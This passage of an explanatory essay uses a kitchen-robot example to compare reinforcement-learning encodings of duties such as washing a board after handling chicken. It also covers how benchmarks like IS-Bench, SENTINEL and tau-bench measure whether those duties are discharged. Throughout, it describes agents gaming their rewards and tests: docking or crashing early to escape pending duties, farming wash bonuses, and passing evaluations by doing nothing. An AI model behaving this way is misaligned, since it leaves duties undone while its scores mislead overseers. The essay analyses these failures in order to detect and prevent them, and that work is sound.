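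To prevent such deadlocks, the designer has to consider uncontrollable events, which the supervisor can't disable. Raman and colleagues use a test from control theory, which requires every uncontrollable event that could follow a permitted sequence of actions to lead to another permitted sequence. In their example, two robots share a storage space that holds one item. The rule lets the first robot pick up an item while the space is full, on the assumption that the second robot will empty it. If the second robot breaks down, the first can't deliver its item within the required five steps, so the rule fails the test. The closest enforceable rule forbids the first robot to pick anything up until the space is empty.

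A supervisor that must guarantee a wash has to forbid chicken whenever the tap might fail, for the same reason that a cost budget of zero does.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that is revised when one of its assumptions turns out to be false. In one example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The shield relies on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the program pauses the agent and weakens the assumption. If no controller can then satisfy all the rules, the program weakens the rules as well. In the kitchen, a designer could write the weaker rule in advance, for example by letting the robot dock if the tap has failed and the robot has alerted the cook.

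Their shield always leaves the agent a way to fulfil its goals, provided the assumptions hold, but it does not force the agent to take it. For example, a robot that may not dock until it has washed, and has no deadline, could wait forever without washing even if a working tap is beside it.

Blocking the dock also leaves the robot other ways to end the episode before the deadline. It can drive off the counter at step 3 and keep its 10 points unless the supervisor disables that too. If the deadline is 50 steps away and the battery lasts 20, the robot only has to wait for the battery to run out. A settlement charge for breakdowns and flat batteries would remove the advantage of both.

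### Removing the ending

If the kitchen runs forever, every deadline arrives. Docking becomes a pause, and any pending duties stay pending during it. The designer can then train the robot to maximise its average reward per step instead of its total reward.

Suppose a new order arrives every four steps, the robot chooses which meal to cook, and each meal uses a fresh board. Cooking chicken and washing the board earns 8 points per order, or 2 per step. Cooking the vegetarian meal earns 1.5 per step, and cooking chicken without washing the board earns (10 − p)/4 per step, where p is the penalty. A penalty above 2 therefore makes cooking chicken and washing the board the best option, as in the one-meal kitchen.

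If orders arrive without a gap, the time spent washing also matters. Cooking chicken and washing the board takes three steps and earns about 2.67 points per step. Cooking the vegetarian meal takes two steps and earns 3 points per step. Cooking chicken without washing the board also takes two steps and earns (10 − p)/2 points per step. The robot therefore leaves the board unwashed if p is below 4 and cooks vegetarian if p is above 4. No value of p makes it cook chicken and wash, although the meals and the wash are worth the same points as before.

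In a process that never ends, a duty with no deadline is a liveness property, and an agent can postpone it indefinitely. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a robot on a bridge that must rescue people who fall into the water. In the version where the rescue is not urgent, safety constraints cannot enforce the duty, because no finite history breaches it. If the process ended, settlement at the end would supply a deadline.

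A small penalty for every step on which the duty is pending would also give the robot a reason to act. Under average reward, any positive penalty is enough for a single duty, because never washing lowers the long-run average and washing once does not. A finite delay doesn't lower it either, so the robot has no incentive to wash after 10 steps rather than 10,000.

A robot that has to stop can instead hand the duty to a successor. The next episode starts with the machine in the state the last episode left it in. If the robot docks right after serving chicken, its successor has one step left to wash the board.

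The handover affects the first robot only if its learning target includes what happens next. If the target for docking is 0, the robot leaves with 10 points and its successor loses 2. If the target includes the value of the next episode, the robot loses the same 2 points whether it washes before docking or leaves the wash to its successor. When the successor is a separate system with its own reward, the designer can deduct 2 points from the first robot for the handover, a settlement charge equal to the loss it passes on. If the duty has no deadline, each successor can pass it to the next.

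### The encodings compared

The table uses the kitchen's usual rewards and shows whether the robot gains by each kind of evasion. Washing loses the robot 2 points unless an entry gives another figure. If washing loses it more than 4 points, none of the charges can make it cook chicken and wash, because the vegetarian meal earns more.

| Encoding | Docking with a wash due | Touching chicken again | Avoiding chicken |
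|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus b for each wash | gain if b is below 2 | gain if b is above 3 | gain only if washing loses more than 4 + b points |
| Penalty at the deadline only | gain | no gain | no gain, since docking early earns more |
| Settlement charge and deadline penalty, both above 2 | no gain | no gain | gain if washing loses more than 4 points, or if the charge is large and accidents end episodes |
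| Deposit above 2 | no gain | no gain | as for settlement, and also if the deposit is large and the refund is discounted without interest |
| Potential-based reward, zero at the end | gain | no gain | no gain, since docking early earns more |
| Docking disabled, deadline penalty above 2 | impossible, but other endings bring a gain | no gain | gain if washing loses more than 4 points; compulsory if the supervisor must guarantee a wash and the tap can fail |
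| Continuing task, deadline penalty above 2 | no ending to use | no gain | gain if washing loses more than 4 points, or if orders arrive without a gap and the penalty is above 4 |

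## Measuring whether duties were discharged

After training a robot under one of these encodings, the designer has to check whether it washes its boards. Researchers commonly describe a constrained agent by its average reward and average cost per episode. If the cost is the number of missed deadlines, three of the four kitchen behaviours have an average cost of zero: washing the board, docking with the board dirty, and never touching chicken.

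### Four counts

The designer can tell these robots apart by counting the duties each one triggered, discharged, breached and left pending at the end of the episode. The last three counts add up to the first unless some duties were cancelled, in which case the designer needs a fifth count.

Suppose a robot triggers 100 duties during a test, discharges 40, breaches 5 and leaves 55 pending. Its breach rate is low, at 5%, but its discharge rate is only 40%. The true rate of neglect is between 5%, if the robot would have gone on to discharge all 55 pending duties, and 60%, if it would have discharged none of them.

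Leaving out the pending duties and dividing 5 by 45 gives 11%, but this assumes that the pending duties would have turned out like the others. The assumption is false for a robot that docks to avoid washing, because it was not going to discharge the duties it leaves pending.

Recording why each episode ended narrows the range. Suppose 50 of the 55 pending duties were left when the robot docked, and the other 5 when the program cut off the simulation. A docked robot cannot wash, so those 50 boards stayed dirty and the rate of neglect is between 55% and 60%. The designer can find out whether the other 5 duties would be discharged by letting each simulation run for three more steps without new orders, so that every deadline arrives.

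Published results often lack these counts. Neufeld and colleagues, for example, did not report pending duties for Pac-Man.

### Trigger rate and episode length

To tell whether a robot avoids duties or seeks them out, the designer needs to compare its four counts with those of an agent trained on the task reward alone. In the kitchen, that agent cooks chicken in every episode and triggers 100 duties in 100 episodes. The table gives the counts for the four behaviours and for the robot that collects a bonus of 4 for each wash until its 100 steps run out.

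| Behaviour in 100 episodes | Triggered | Discharged | Breached | Pending | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook chicken, wash and dock | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cook chicken and let the deadline pass | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Cook chicken and dock at once | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Cook vegetarian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Keep touching chicken and washing | 4,900 | 4,900 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

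The bonus collector has a perfect discharge rate, but its trigger rate is 49 times that of the comparison agent. The vegetarian robot's discharge rate is undefined because it triggered no duties. Its trigger rate of zero shows that it avoided chicken, but not whether doing so was prudent or evasive. A robot that blocks its own sink to escape the duty would raise the count of cancelled duties.

An agent that works half as long as another has fewer chances to trigger a duty, so the designer should compare triggers per order as well as per episode, and give both agents the same orders.

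Episode length can reveal early endings. In the earlier example with a dessert worth 1 point, the deadline penalty made the robot dock at step 3 instead of step 4. If episodes get shorter after the designer adds a penalty, that is a reason to check how they end. But episode length isn't a reliable test on its own. Without the dessert, the robot docks at step 3 with or without the penalty, and only the pending count shows the problem.

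### An average cost of exactly 25

The results published with *OmniSafe*, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), show how ending episodes early can distort an average cost. The library includes two versions of Sun and colleagues' early-termination method, for which the researchers set a cost limit of 25 per episode. They explain in a footnote that the method stops an episode when violations exceed the permitted range, which is why some of the average costs in their table are exactly 25.00.

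If the program stops each episode as soon as its cost reaches 25, no episode can cost more than that. Any episode that cost less would lower the average, so an average of 25.00 means that practically every test episode reached the limit. The average shows that the cut-off worked, but not that the agent had learned to keep its costs low. It also does not show how soon the agent reached the limit, since an agent that accumulates a cost of 25 in the first 50 steps has the same average as one that takes 900 steps.

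An average cost of 25.00 also satisfies the constraint exactly, while an agent that finishes its episodes with a slightly higher cost fails it. In one of the driving tasks, the TRPO algorithm earned an average reward of 36.60 at a cost of 55.58 without a cost constraint. With a Lagrange multiplier, it earned 27.04 at a cost of 26.80, just over the limit. With early termination, it earned 22.09. Either shorter episodes or more cautious driving would explain the lower reward, and the table does not give episode lengths.

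The same thing can happen in the kitchen. Suppose the program records each neglected board before the next meal starts, and ends a ten-meal day at the second neglected board. One robot neglects its first two boards, so its day ends after two meals. Another washes eight boards and neglects the last two. Both have a cost of 2, but the first robot breached all its duties and the second breached 20%.

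Ji and colleagues tested agents on navigation and speed-limit tasks with no event-triggered duties. Their figures illustrate a problem with averages but don't measure how often agents neglect such duties.

### Household robots that must switch off the stove

Several benchmarks for household robots include event-triggered duties. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts vision-language models, which take images and text as input, in control of a simulated robot. It has 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks. About a quarter of the risks require a precaution before a risky action, such as moving an oil bottle off the stove before turning it on. The other 75.8% require an action afterwards, such as turning the stove off after use. These later actions are event-triggered duties without a deadline.

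At each step, the model receives camera images and a list of its past actions and chooses one of 18 skills. One of the skills, DONE, declares the task finished. The researchers call their main measure safety recall:

safety recall = triggered safety conditions that the agent met / triggered safety conditions

For duties that arise after an action, the discharge rate is the share of triggered duties that the model meets. If a stove is still on when the model chooses DONE, the duty to turn it off counts as triggered but not met, so stopping early does not raise the rate. Without a deadline, however, turning the stove off at the last moment counts as much as turning it off right after cooking.

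The table gives results for four models that received only a general reminder to consider hazards. A safe success is a completed task in which the model also met every triggered condition.

| Model | Tasks completed | Safe successes | Precautions met | Later duties discharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 23.5% | 82.4% |
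| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5% | 27.3% | 19.4% | 53.2% |

The models handled the later duties much better than the precautions. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out a later duty from the text of its past actions, whereas a precaution depends more on noticing a hazard in the images. The list of past actions works much like a trace, so these models had a record of the trigger, unlike the kitchen robot that sees only an empty counter.

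Asking the models to list the risks before planning raised the share of precautions they took, but they completed fewer tasks as a result. GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 81.3% to 53.8%. When the researchers instead stated the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o met 91.2% of all triggered conditions, up from 61.5%, and still completed 76.3% of its tasks.

The results with stated conditions also show why the number of triggers matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 92.2% of its triggered conditions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet met 87.6%. The paper gives only percentages, but the smallest counts that fit them are 94 out of 102 for Gemini and 106 out of 121 for Claude. If these are the true counts, Claude met more conditions in total because it triggered more. Claude also completed 83.8% of its tasks and Gemini 66.3%, so some of Gemini's higher rate may come from tasks in which it never reached the risky action.

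A weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, met 100% of its precautions in the same setting but completed under 2% of its tasks. Its percentages are consistent with the model triggering only one precaution, which it met, and 21 later duties, of which it discharged 3.

### Tests written in temporal logic

In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) write safety rules for household robots as temporal-logic formulas. One rule is that if the stove is on, the robot must eventually turn it off. Under the finite-trace reading of "eventually", a duty still pending when the trace ends counts as a failure. The researchers leave out rules with time limits because current household simulators do not model time accurately enough. The tests therefore can't check a duty such as washing a board within three steps.

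They first check the model's plan against the formulas, then run the actions in a simulator. For the second check, they merge several runs into a tree to test whether a rule holds on every branch. They point out that this can find violations but cannot guarantee safety, since the tree contains only the runs they sampled.

On 91 long household tasks, 89.9% of GPT-5.5's plans and 91.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's plans were safe. In the simulated runs, the figures were 67.3% and 55.0%. The simulation also tests for physical hazards that don't show up in a plan, such as a phone getting wet, so the drop does not measure forgotten duties. The safety score combines all the rules, so it does not give a separate discharge rate for duties like turning off the stove.

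A model can also score high on safety while completing few tasks. Among the models that worked from images, Gemma 3 27B had the highest share of safe runs, 77.3%, and the lowest share of completed tasks, 30.5%. Only 15.6% of its runs were both safe and successful, so about 62% were safe but unsuccessful, compared with 25% for GPT-5. A robot can satisfy the stove rule by never lighting the stove, but the scores do not show how many of the unsuccessful runs were safe because the robot never triggered a rule.

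Other benchmarks are less suited to measuring whether duties were discharged. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) focuses largely on whether agents reject hazardous tasks, and an agent that rejects a task never triggers the duties that come with it. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) requires that neither an action nor the state it leads to introduce a hazard. This requirement covers a stove left on, but it covers a contaminated board only if the simulator records contamination.

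All these results concern omissions by models following instructions in a prompt. The researchers did not train these models with the bonuses, penalties or deposits described here, so a stove left on is not evidence that any of those encodings failed. The models did much better when Lu and colleagues stated the safety conditions, which suggests that many omissions occurred because the models did not recognise the duty. The kitchen robot docks early for a different reason. The agents that Li and Shi trained with penalties and credits are closer to a test of an encoding, but counting their violations leaves the same gap as any other breach count.

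To compare encodings, a researcher would have to train agents in the same environment with the same task reward, change only the encoding, and report the four counts, the trigger rate and the episode length for each encoding.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

A test can also reward inaction by mistake. In τ-bench, a language model acts as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop and can edit a database. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the agent succeeds if and only if the database ends up in the expected state. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. For these, the database is expected to stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes.

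Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent that returns empty responses passes all of them without looking up a ticket or reading the rules. It therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scores 35%. The researchers found a similar fault in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The language model that grades its answers accepts an empty reply when the correct answer is "N/A".

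*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists results on 50 airline tasks for models from 2025, all with the same supporting software. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, GPT-5 30% and o3 20%, so GPT-5 and o3 scored below the 38% baseline for an agent that does nothing. They presumably lost points by making changes they should not have made, by failing tasks that required a change, or both.

Even a score above the baseline is hard to interpret. If 38% of those 50 tasks were impossible, 19 were impossible and the other 31 required a change. An agent that scores 54% passed 27 tasks. It may have passed all 19 impossible tasks and only 8 of the others (26%), or none of the impossible tasks and 27 of the others (87%). Reporting the two groups separately would remove the uncertainty.

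Checking only failed runs would miss an agent that passes by doing nothing. In one of the checks in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read transcripts of failed airline runs and judged whether the agent or the benchmark was to blame. This can identify good conduct that the benchmark marked as a failure.

Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting suitable baselines alongside results. Two useful baselines for a test of duties are an agent that does nothing and an agent that triggers the duty and then stops. The second matters more in the kitchen example because a robot that serves chicken and docks completes the task, while a robot that never cooks fails it.

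Suppose a test consists of 62 chicken orders and 38 vegetarian ones, and the robot passes an order if it serves the meal and misses no deadline. A robot that always docks right after serving, without cleaning the board, passes all 100. If the test also requires a clean board at the end, it passes only the 38 vegetarian orders. The discharge rate counts only the chicken orders, because vegetarian orders trigger no duties, so it is 0 out of 62 under either rule.
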